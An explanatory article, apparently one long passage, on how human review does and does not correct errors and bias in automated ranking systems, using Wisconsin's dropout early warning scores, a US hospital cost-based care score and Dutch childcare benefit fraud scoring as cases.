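# Failures of automated recommendation and ranking systems, and what human review does about them

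## How ranking systems work and what it means for a person to review them

Automated recommendation and ranking systems are computer programs that score people or things and sort them by score. Hospitals use them to pick patients for extra care, welfare offices to pick claims for investigation, employers to sort applications, courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and social media companies to order posts. Many are learned systems, meaning that software fitted the scoring rule to past data and nobody wrote it by hand. Some have harmed people or discriminated against them. The usual safeguard is human review, in which a person examines a single output, before or after it takes effect, and can change it. How well this works depends a good deal on what caused the system's errors, and on some counterintuitive arithmetic.

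### From past records to a ranked list

From 2012 to 2023, for example, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran the Dropout Early Warning System. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the system gave educators a risk score for every pupil in grades six to nine, based on more than 40 facts about each one.

A system like this starts with records, here the files of past pupils who have graduated or left school. Its designers choose a target, the outcome that the software must learn to predict. In Wisconsin the target was graduation. The software then looks for a rule that predicts each past pupil's outcome as closely as possible from what the school knew at the time. According to *Identifying At-Risk K-12 Students in Multimodal Online Environments* (2020), the Wisconsin system searched through candidate models, kept some of the best and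 averaged them into one. The finished rule gives each current pupil a score, in this case an estimated probability of graduating.

A score has no effect until someone acts on it. If a school has 400 pupils and mentors for 30, someone might sort the pupils by score, lowest chance of graduating first, and draw a line, called the threshold, under the thirtieth. The thirtieth pupil might have an estimated 71% chance of graduating and the thirty-first 72%, but only the thirtieth gets a mentor. A school with 60 mentors would draw the line further down the list. It would reach more of the pupils who were going to drop out, but it would also mentor more who were going to graduate anyway. It would accept more false positives (people the system wrongly flags) in return for fewer false negatives (people it wrongly passes over). Facts about the pupils don't determine where the threshold should be. In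 Wisconsin, schools had more than the threshold to decide, because the department gave them no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did with them.

### Where faults enter

Something can go wrong at each step. The target may be a poor stand-in for what the institution cares about. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, treats choosing a target as a value judgement that can turn need into a predicted cost and merit into a score. The records may carry old bias. If teachers wrote up one group's misconduct more readily than another's, the software learns the teachers' habits along with the pupils'. A feature may work as a proxy for a protected trait, so that a postcode reveals race even after the designers have deleted the column for race. Inputs may be faulty at run time, for instance when a database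 returns zero absences for a child who has missed a month. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, remark that such glitches are fairly common but few organisations admit to them. Finally, the system may change its own later data. If mentors keep flagged pupils in school, the next records will show such pupils graduating, and a rule fitted to those records will rate similar pupils as safe.

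### Approval, supervision and appeal

The school could require approval before each decision, so that its counsellor has to sign a form before any pupil joins the mentoring programme. It could instead use supervision with occasional intervention, where the software automatically enrols everyone below the threshold while the counsellor watches the list and strikes off names that look wrong. Or it could rely on appeal, where nobody checks beforehand but a parent who objects can ask the school to look again.

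Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish approval from supervision by what happens when the person does nothing. An approver is a "gate", because no decision comes out without their signature. A supervisor is a "switch", someone who can divert a process that otherwise runs by itself. A compulsory sign-off is still a gate even when it has become routine. An older scale of automation levels puts "the computer acts if the human approves" just one step away from "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time", but Baum and Laux think the two differ in kind. This seems right if the concern is tired reviewers, since every output goes through when a supervisor stops paying attention, whereas files pile up when an approver stops working.

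Approvers usually respond to a backlog by signing faster. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each decision the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping at high volume. Supervision preserves the system's speed but depends on the supervisor's vigilance, which declines over time.

Appeal has a different weakness, because it relies on the affected person to notice that something went wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, observes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people don't always know an automated system has made a decision about them. A pupil whom the system wrongly passed over gets no letter to contest. Appeals will therefore tend to reveal errors that people are notified about and miss those where someone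 was passed over without notice.

A reviewer also needs real power to change the output, which an organisation can grant formally but withhold in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with its own level of support. Client advisers had formal authority to override the category. According to the EDPS, they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. Laws differ over whether such an arrangement counts as human involvement, but it barely counts as review by the definition used here.

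### Review and audit

An audit examines many outputs together to find patterns that no single output shows. Suppose that, among pupils who would have graduated anyway, the Wisconsin-style system wrongly flags 50 out of 1,000 in one racial group and 100 out of 1,000 in another. A counsellor who opens any of those 150 files would find an ordinary mistake. She could correct every one she saw and still not know that the system made twice as many in one group, because finding that out requires counting the mistakes in each group.

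Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, draw the same distinction between real-time oversight, in which a person halts or overrides individual outputs, and systemic oversight, in which people monitor aggregate data over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. Their example of systemic oversight concerns fairness between groups. The EDPS, in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), suggests that auditors sample a set share of the decision logs, for example 10%, and include both positive and negative outcomes. The second condition is easy to overlook, but auditors who review only flagged pupils can't find false negatives.

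Audits usually come too late to help the people in the sample. An audit in June can fix next year's scores, but a pupil who needed a mentor the previous October depended on the counsellor noticing at the time.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

One way reviewers go wrong is automation bias, which means following a system's output even though available information shows that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide it into errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, the boy who falls asleep in class every morning isn't on the list, so the counsellor never asks about him. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong recommendation without taking in the evidence against it. The system flags a girl for her absences, and the counsellor puts her in the programme without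 reading the note in her file that says she was in hospital.

Automation bias increases with task complexity and time pressure, and decreases when people have to answer to others for their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did labelling tasks with suggestions from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they already liked AI.

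Algorithm aversion means ignoring a system's output even though it is better than one's own judgement. It typically starts after people see the system make mistakes. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) describes the effect as cumulative, with each perceived mistake making the overseer reject the system's outputs more often. Some people knowingly accept lower accuracy in exchange for some control.

De-Arteaga and colleagues note that research on automation bias has mostly looked at cockpits, medical diagnosis and industrial control, where a person could in principle find out the right answer on the spot. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly looked at forecasts of what people will do, where every forecaster, human or machine, is wrong fairly often and everybody can see it. Dropout prediction is a forecast of this kind, so a school counsellor seems more likely to show algorithm aversion than automation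 bias. This is only a guess, because the pattern in the research may reflect what researchers chose to study as much as how reviewers behave.

### The arithmetic of review

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a pupil gets a mentor. With only two possible answers, overturning a wrong one always produces the right one, and overturning a right one always produces a wrong one. Let the system err in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct outputs. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

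*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The left-hand term covers the system's errors that the reviewer missed, and the right-hand term covers the new errors that the reviewer made.

Review can add more errors than it removes, even when the system and the reviewer both seem fairly accurate. For example, the system might be wrong 5% of the time, and the reviewer might catch half of its errors and overturn only 5% of its correct outputs. Out of 10,000 pupils, the system gets 500 wrong. The reviewer fixes 250 of those but overturns 475 of the 9,500 that the system got right. That leaves 725 wrong decisions, or 7.25%, which is 45% more than the system would have made alone.

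For review to help, the error that remains has to be smaller than *e*:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f* < *e*

Subtract *e*(1 − *d*) from both sides and (1 − *e*)*f* < *ed* remains, which gives

*d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

At *e* = 5% the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05, or 19, so the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. The counsellor above is 10 times as likely. Equivalently, more than half of a reviewer's overrides (departures from the system's recommendation) must be correct. Of the counsellor's 725 overrides, 250 were correct, about a third.

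| System's error rate *e* | *d*/*f* must exceed | Highest *f* allowed if *d* = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.05% |

A reviewer who accepts every output has *d* = 0 and *f* = 0, and leaves the error unchanged. Automation bias this strong makes review useless. Algorithm aversion raises *f*, which can make review harmful.

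A *d* of 50% may well be generous. People do sometimes catch the machine's errors, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) calls the research mixed. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If those had been yes-or-no decisions by a system with a 5% error rate, a doctor who caught 30% of the errors would have introduced more errors than they fixed if they spoiled more than about 1.6% of the correct decisions. For forecasts, *d* also has a ceiling, because some pupils will drop out for reasons nobody could have known in seventh grade.

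A high *d* can mislead if nobody looks at *f*. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports a case of this, with language models in place of human reviewers. A model that checked its own work found errors at the highest rate of any set-up tested, but accuracy did not improve significantly, because the model also rejected 35% of the answers that were already right. The damage stayed small only because the model usually gave the same correct answer again when asked to revise, whereas a human reviewer's override normally stands.

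Part of the trouble is how readily a reviewer intervenes, which is distinct from how well she can tell right from wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) separates the two using signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception. Sensitivity is *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve. The criterion is the amount of evidence a reviewer wants before she acts. The counsellor with *d* = 50% and *f* = 5% has a sensitivity of about 1.64. If she were equally sensitive but more reluctant to intervene, she could have *d* = 25% and *f* = 1%, and the error after review would be 4.7%. Her best possible criterion lowers it to about 4.6%, but requires her to let five out of six of the system's errors pass. The gain is only 0.4 percentage points, which is small for the amount of reading involved. A manager who rewards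 her only for errors caught will encourage her to intervene more readily when she should be more reluctant.

She does much better if she reads only the files where the system is shaky. Suppose it errs in 30% of the cases near the threshold. The break-even ratio there is about 2.3, and with her original *d* and *f* she brings the error down from 30% to 18.5%. (This assumes that borderline files are no harder for her than the rest, which is probably optimistic.)

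So far every error has counted the same and the reviewer's time has cost nothing. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which deals with software that reads financial papers, gives a rule with both costs in it. Review an output only if

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

where *q* is the probability that the output is right, *r* the chance of error that remains after review, *c* the cost of a review and *L* the loss from an error. If a review costs €2, an error €100, and reviewed outputs are still wrong 3% of the time, it pays to review anything with less than a 95% chance of being right. If an error costs €1,000, the cut-off moves up to 96.8%. With the counsellor's 7.25% in place of *r*, a system that is right 95% of the time never qualifies, even if she works for free.

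False positives and false negatives seldom do equal harm. A pupil who drops out for lack of a mentor loses far more than the school loses on a mentor nobody needed. If most of the counsellor's 475 new errors are unnecessary mentors and most of her 250 corrections are pupils who get a mentor they needed, the school may be right to keep her even though she adds more errors than she corrects. To find out, the school should count the two kinds of error separately.

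### Why rare errors are hard to review

As a system's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the break-even ratio rises from 19 to 99. The reviewer also tends to get worse at catching errors as the system improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points to evidence that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, and concludes that better accuracy can raise the cost of checking. Gaube and colleagues add that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that an organisation installs an automatic controller because it does the work better than the operator, then gives the operator the "impossible task" of making sure that it is working properly.

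Paying reviewers for accuracy doesn't easily keep them careful. Knowledge at Wharton, in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, reports work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what it takes to do so. In a simplified version, a careful check takes the reviewer effort she values at €1 and catches half the errors, she never spoils a good output, and her employer pays a bonus for every case that turns out right. Checking raises her chance of the bonus by half the error rate, so it is worth her while only if the bonus is at least €1 divided by half the error rate. That is €40 per case at a 5% error rate, €200 at 1%, and €2,000 at 0.1%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI's accuracy improves.

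The EDPS checklist includes a partial remedy, which is to add simulated anomalies to the reviewer's queue and record how she responds. The anomalies keep her attentive by giving her something to find. Her responses also provide an estimate of *d*, which is otherwise hard to get when a pupil's outcome is known only five years later and the mentoring itself may have changed it. Adding correct cases that look odd would provide an estimate of *f* in the same way.

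In the same checklist, the EDPS says that a system needing frequent human intervention to avoid harm is unfit for use until its makers have fixed it. Given the arithmetic, the systems an ordinary reviewer can improve on may largely be those that err too often to be used. Reviewers can still help with usable systems, mostly in borderline cases, but less than the phrase "a human checks every decision" suggests.

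A low *e* can be misleading, because *e* only measures how far the system's outputs differ from the target. If the target is a poor stand-in for what the institution cares about, the system can pick the wrong people even when *e* is very low, and a reviewer who judges each case against the same target will agree with it. A hospital programme that ranked patients by expected cost had this problem.

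## A hospital programme that ranked patients by expected cost

Many American hospitals run care management programmes that give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointment slots and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to work out who needs them most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

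### How patients got in

The score used insurance claims from the previous year, which gave each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. It did not use race. It predicted the total cost of the patient's care in the following year.

The large academic hospital in the study had two thresholds. The system automatically identified everyone above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital gave their primary care doctors some background from the patients' records and claims, and asked the doctors to consider whether the programme would help. Doctors got no such prompt about patients ranked lower. Patients between the two thresholds stayed out if their doctor did nothing, so the review they received was review by approval.

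Only 1.3% of the yearly patient records in the study were for patients in the programme. The system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile, who are 3% of patients by definition, so more than half of them can't have joined. This is partly because eligibility also depended on administrative rules, including rules about which practice a patient attended and whether she lived in a nursing home.

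### Sicker at the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. They compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern, with worse diabetes, kidney function and anaemia among Black patients at any given score. Based on earlier research, the difference in long-term blood sugar implied a 30% difference in death rates.

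To estimate how this affected selection, the researchers simulated a different list using the 97th percentile as the cutoff. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The second figure is probably too high as a forecast of what a better score would do. The swaps only went one way, so a very sick White patient below the line never moved up. The simulation also used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no one could have known in advance. When the researchers later trained a real predictor on health, about 27% of its highest-risk group was Black, still nearly twice the 14% for a cost predictor they built the same way.

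### Why an accurate score discriminated

Suppose Ann, who is White, and Beth, who is Black, are both 55 and both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and anaemia. Ann sees a specialist every few months, and her care costs $12,000 a year. Beth finds it hard to get time off work, the clinic is two bus rides away, and the last doctor she saw there dismissed her complaints of pain, so she skips appointments and her care costs $10,200. The software uses last year's claims for both women to predict, correctly, that Beth will cost less than Ann again next year.

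If the threshold is $11,000 of predicted spending, Ann gets a nurse and Beth doesn't. Beth would have to become ill enough to need another $800 of care to reach it. This is why Black patients who reach the threshold tend to be sicker than White patients who do.

Ann and Beth are fictional, but the $1,800 difference in their costs is about the average in the study. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific conditions. They had fewer surgical stays and specialist visits, and more of their costs came from emergency departments and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of cover can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poverty, transport, distrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudices. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients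 to a Black or a White doctor. The patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black.

The researchers test for bias by asking whether patients with the same score go on to have the same average outcome, whatever their race. If *R* is the score and *Y* the outcome, an unbiased score satisfies

E[*Y* | *R*, White] = E[*Y* | *R*, Black]

The score shows little racial bias in predicting cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But it shows clear bias in predicting chronic conditions. As long as equally ill patients of different races cost different amounts, a score that predicts cost accurately must be biased in predicting health.

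An audit could have missed the problem. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body for people who calculate insurance risks, had already evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. An auditor who split those results by race would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they could link the scores to diagnoses and laboratory results, which gave them a measure of need separate from cost. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) addresses the general problem of testing whether an algorithm measures what it is supposed to measure and not something closely related.

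The manufacturer had sensible reasons for predicting cost. Sicker people generally cost more, insurers already hold clean data on spending, and the programme existed partly to save money. But the evidence on care management suggests that it doesn't reduce costs overall. It mostly prevents sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Even if the hospital's only aim were to save money, predicting emergency visits and hospital stays might have worked better.

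### What the doctors changed

Doctors had the chance to correct some of this, because they knew their patients and the hospital had given them information beyond the score. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who actually enrolled with groups of the same size selected by four simulated rules.

| How patients enter the programme | Black share of those enrolled | Share of all active chronic conditions |
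|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Selecting patients purely on predicted cost would produce a group that is 17.2% Black, and selecting purely on predicted health would produce one that is 29.2% Black. The patients actually enrolled were 19.2% Black, so the doctors closed about a sixth of the gap.

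Even a sixth may be an overestimate. The random rule picks patients by lottery, at the rate that people with similar scores actually enrolled, and produces a Black share of 18.3%. The actual share was 0.9 of a percentage point higher. That difference could reflect the doctors' skill in choosing among patients with similar scores, but it is small enough that it could easily be chance (the paper reports *P* = 0.83). The patients who enrolled were also no sicker than those picked by lottery, accounting for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions against 3.4%. A predictor trained on health, choosing among patients with the same scores, found patients with nearly twice as many conditions, so there were sicker patients the doctors could have chosen.

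The figures show that the whole arrangement, including the doctors, left most of the bias in place. They don't quite show that the doctors exercised no judgement. The simulations ignore the eligibility rules, and the data don't record what each doctor decided about each patient, so nobody can calculate from them how many of the score's errors the doctors caught or how many errors they introduced. Some doctors may have chosen suitable patients whom an administrative rule then excluded.

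A doctor could easily miss the problem. Suppose Beth's score is at the 90th percentile. Her doctor sees a fairly sick woman with a fairly high score, which looks right. The evidence that something is wrong is in Ann's file at another practice. Ann has the same illnesses, but her score is at the 98th percentile. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could result from undertreatment. The vendor called the score a measure of risk, and a doctor who accepted that description had little reason to ask what it predicted.

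A doctor who suspected the pattern would still have struggled to confirm it from her own patients. She would need to compare Black and White patients with the same score, and at the upper threshold the average difference is one chronic condition. If the number of conditions among such patients has a standard deviation of, say, 2.5, then a comparison of 12 Black patients with 12 White ones has a standard error of about one condition, which is as large as the difference itself. With several hundred patients of each race the difference would be unmistakable, but no single doctor has that many near the threshold.

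### A different target

The researchers trained three new predictors on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. All three used the same method and left out race, differing only in what they were trained to predict.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
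| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Ranking patients by health instead of cost nearly doubles the share of selected patients who are Black. The selected patients then account for 12.1% of all spending, down from 16.5%. This is a modest loss for a hospital that wants to find its most expensive patients, but the new ranking also selects patients with more of the illness that the programme is supposed to manage.

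After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on its own national data and confirmed the result. Among 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance, it found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and kept the rest of the model the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They measured this reduction on existing data, not on patients selected using a new score. They planned to include an improved version in a later release.

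The manufacturer's replication makes it unlikely that the bias was limited to one hospital, but it covers only the score. The evidence about doctors comes from one hospital and is more than a decade old. Doctors elsewhere might have done more to correct the bias if they had better information or a firmer instruction to look beyond the score.

Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of need. A condition is recorded only if a doctor diagnoses it, so someone like Beth, who skips appointments, may be sicker than her records indicate. If so, the study underestimates the bias, and a score trained on diagnoses would keep some of it. A deeper problem is that the hospital wants to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme. Hospitals assume that these are the sickest patients, and the study accepts that assumption to compare scores. If the programme helps moderately ill people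 more than very ill people, ranking by illness would pick the wrong patients too.

### Newer tools and US rules

Some newer clinical software has no prediction target that a hospital could replace in this way. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), which examines how language models allocate medical resources, cites the cost score alongside later findings of demographic bias in GPT-4's clinical recommendations and racial bias in computer-generated radiology reports. Nobody trained GPT-4 to predict medical spending, so if it ranks patients unfairly, the repair will probably be harder than replacing a single column of data.

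US regulators have written rules on clinical tools, though the cost score is not a neat fit for them. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a regulation that applies the ban to tools supporting decisions about patient care. Since May 2025 hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use a protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A letter to hospitals and insurers from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), suggests ways to do this, including having staff override discriminatory outputs and auditing how tools perform in practice.

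The cost score used age and sex but not race. Those two inputs would seem to bring it under the duty, but a hospital that followed them up would be looking for discrimination against women or older people. One check in the letter is whether a tool's output varies with its measurement of race. The cost score would have passed because it had no such measurement. HHS may have intended something broader, since the letter also discusses pulse oximeters, which can overestimate blood oxygen in patients with darker skin even though race is not an input.

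The law firm DLA Piper (2024) warned that a rule aimed at race inputs could push the industry towards race-blind tools that are biased in less visible ways. There is some evidence of such bias. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compared two versions of a disease risk score and found that the race-blind version underestimated the risk of Black participants, likely in part because their records of family history were less complete. Black people made up 74.4% of those placed in the top half for risk when the score included race, and 66.1% when it did not.

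In October 2025, a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 regulation that dealt with gender identity. The other provisions, including the section on clinical tools, remain in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

A change in July 2026 probably matters more for scores like this one. HHS ended liability for "disparate impact" under its regulations for Title VI, the older civil rights law on race discrimination in federally funded programmes. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of services for older people, explains that those regulations used to cover conduct with a discriminatory effect as well as a discriminatory purpose. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. The cost score had a large discriminatory effect, but there was no sign of intent, and the researchers describe its bias as inadvertent. Section 1557 has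 its own regulation, but its ban on race discrimination comes from Title VI, so it is unclear how far HHS would now pursue a hospital over a score that never used race.

Hospitals are also about to lose a source of information about the predictive tools they use. Since January 2025, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified health record software that offered a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, including its intended use, the data it learned from and how its makers had validated it. A hospital that read this list closely might have noticed that a "risk" score had learned from spending. In October 2026 the federal office for health information technology dropped the requirement, which Pennic (2026) describes in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* as the elimination of AI "model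 cards". The new rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect in late December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January, after which hospitals that want to know what their scores predict will have to ask the vendor.

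## Fraud scores for benefit claimants in the Netherlands and Britain

Welfare agencies also rank people by score, but a high score leads to an investigation, whereas at the hospital it led to help from a nurse. So the people harmed are mostly false positives. Unlike the patients the hospital passed over, they usually find out that something has gone wrong and can appeal. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, tens of thousands of parents found out, but many fought the decisions for years without success.

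In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a machine-learning system that counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Although people often describe the affair as the work of a racist algorithm, that system probably never selected most of the parents whom the state has since recognised as victims. Much of the damage came from the law, officials' suspicion and separate fraud investigations.

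### How the Dutch model chose claims

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare, from a third for well-off families to up to 96% for poor ones. It pays in advance and settles up afterwards, so honest parents can end up owing money, and fraud is fairly easy. One criminal group registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Fighting fraud became a priority, and in April 2013 the tax authority's benefits office began using a "risk classification model" for childcare and rent benefits.

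The Dutch finance ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), explains how the model worked. Staff supplied examples of claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect, along with indicators such as income, number of children, whether the parent had a partner, and how far the nursery was from home. The software calculated how much weight to give each indicator. Every month, before payments went out, it gave each new or changed claim a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that something in it was incorrect, whether through fraud or an honest mistake. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Officials reviewed as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had staff for, so the threshold for review depended on the number of staff.

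One indicator recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and a "no" raised the score. In its 2020 report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found this unlawful and discriminatory. Nationality has some bearing on the benefit, because a foreign parent must be living in the Netherlands lawfully to receive it, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. Foreign parents who were entitled to the benefit therefore got the same extra risk as those who were not.

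The model changed as staff gave it new examples. Many were claims the model had selected, but staff also added some at random. Without the random ones, the model would have learned only from claims that already looked risky. Over the years, the examples included more correct claims from foreign parents, and the model gave nationality less weight. Staff dropped the nationality indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019 because it no longer helped much with prediction, not because anyone had decided it was unfair.

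The other indicators still picked out much the same people. In late 2019 the benefits office finally examined who had the 1,000 highest childcare scores. People without Dutch nationality were over-represented, as were single parents, city dwellers and families with incomes under €20,000. This is partly because the poorest families receive the largest benefits. But a later analysis found that an indicator labelled "age-BSN", after the Dutch citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. The label suggests that it measured how recently someone had received their number, which would make it a proxy for immigration.

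The authorities had an early warning in 2013, when the deputy national ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator. After hearing the benefits office's explanation, the deputy ombudsman said that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect. An audit would have shown whether they were, but the office went six years without one.

### Review without reasons

Suppose Efua, a Ghanaian citizen with two children and no partner, earns €18,000 a year. Her childcare costs €20,000 a year. The benefit covers 96% of that, or €19,200, and she pays the other €800. In March she reports extra hours, and the changed claim gets a high score. She keeps receiving the old amount, but the increase waits until an official looks at the claim. A first-time applicant would receive nothing in the meantime, sometimes for several months.

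The official can see Efua's nationality, but not her score or why the model picked her. He compares her claim with the legal requirements and, if something seems wrong, writes to ask for documents. If she doesn't send them all, he can reduce or stop the benefit.

The law required officials to send a reminder before stopping a claim, but they often didn't. Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits office's study of its own files, includes a sample of 100 childcare claims that the model selected and officials then stopped. Officials had asked for documents in 92 of these cases and received an incomplete reply or none in 88. They sent a reminder in only 6 of those 88.

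Hiding the score removes one source of automation bias, because an official who doesn't know that a claim scored 0.93 can't defer to the number. He can still guess that a claim is in his queue because something about it looked risky. But unless he is told the reason, he can't see that nationality helped to put it there. He can judge whether Efua's claim is correct, but he doesn't know enough to object that the model shouldn't have picked her.

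In all, officials reviewed nearly 93,000 claims that the model had selected, about 67,000 for rent and 26,000 for childcare. They reduced or stopped 60 to 70% of them. This high share could be due to a good model or a strict law. If the rules demanded enough paperwork, officials might have found something to correct in a large share of claims picked at random.

Some of the corrections were also wrong. The Ministerie van Financiën admits that officials wrongly cut benefits when parents hadn't sent documents or when the office had failed to record them properly. The model was trained on claims that officials had reviewed. If the wrong corrections were included, the model would have learned to flag parents who have trouble with paperwork, and each new round of reviews would have seemed to confirm the pattern.

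### Why appeals failed

Suppose the official discovers that Efua paid only €500 of her €800. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax authority could reclaim the whole benefit and stop future payments if a parent's contribution was incomplete or a signature was missing from the childcare contract. Efua would owe €19,200 because she was €300 short. If she had been equally short the year before, she would owe up to €38,400, more than two years' income.

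Officials could also label her a fraudster, however small the mistake. Parents with that label who owed more than €3,000 automatically received another, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which barred them from repaying in instalments. The €3,000 limit was a written rule, not part of a learned system, and the authority used it to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. The authority applied the label to 12% of the childcare claims that the model had selected and to less than 1% of the rent claims. Dienst Toeslagen suggests that automatic limits of this kind may explain the difference.

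Efua could object to the benefits office and then go to court. People filed about 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals over the 93,000 claims that the model selected. In the office's sample of 600 such childcare claims, 67 parents had objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them had succeeded. The sample doesn't represent all claims, because the researchers chose fixed numbers for each outcome, and the figures don't show whether the successes came before or after the affair became public. Still, the figures suggest that many of the original decisions were wrong and that most people never challenged them.

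Parents who did challenge a decision often didn't know what the problem was. Amnesty International reports that the authority consistently refused to say which information was wrong or which document was missing. Efua might send her contract three times when the official wanted a bank statement, and the office could also lose what she sent.

If Efua went to court, a judge who checked whether she had paid her full contribution would find that she hadn't, and the accepted reading of the law then required her to repay everything. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, kept to this all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. An appeal can correct a mistake in applying a rule, but a judge who correctly applies a bad rule will reach the same result as the official. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired the parliamentary inquiry into the affair, said that all three branches of the state,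 including the courts, had been blind. A speech in the lower house of parliament described fighting the system as practically hopeless from the start (Tweede Kamer, 2024).

### How much of the harm came from the model

Some parents came under suspicion without any score. From 2013 a team of tax and benefits officials investigated organised fraud, often by looking at everyone who used a particular childcare provider. They also searched by nationality. In one case, according to Amnesty International, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that this use of nationality was discriminatory too.

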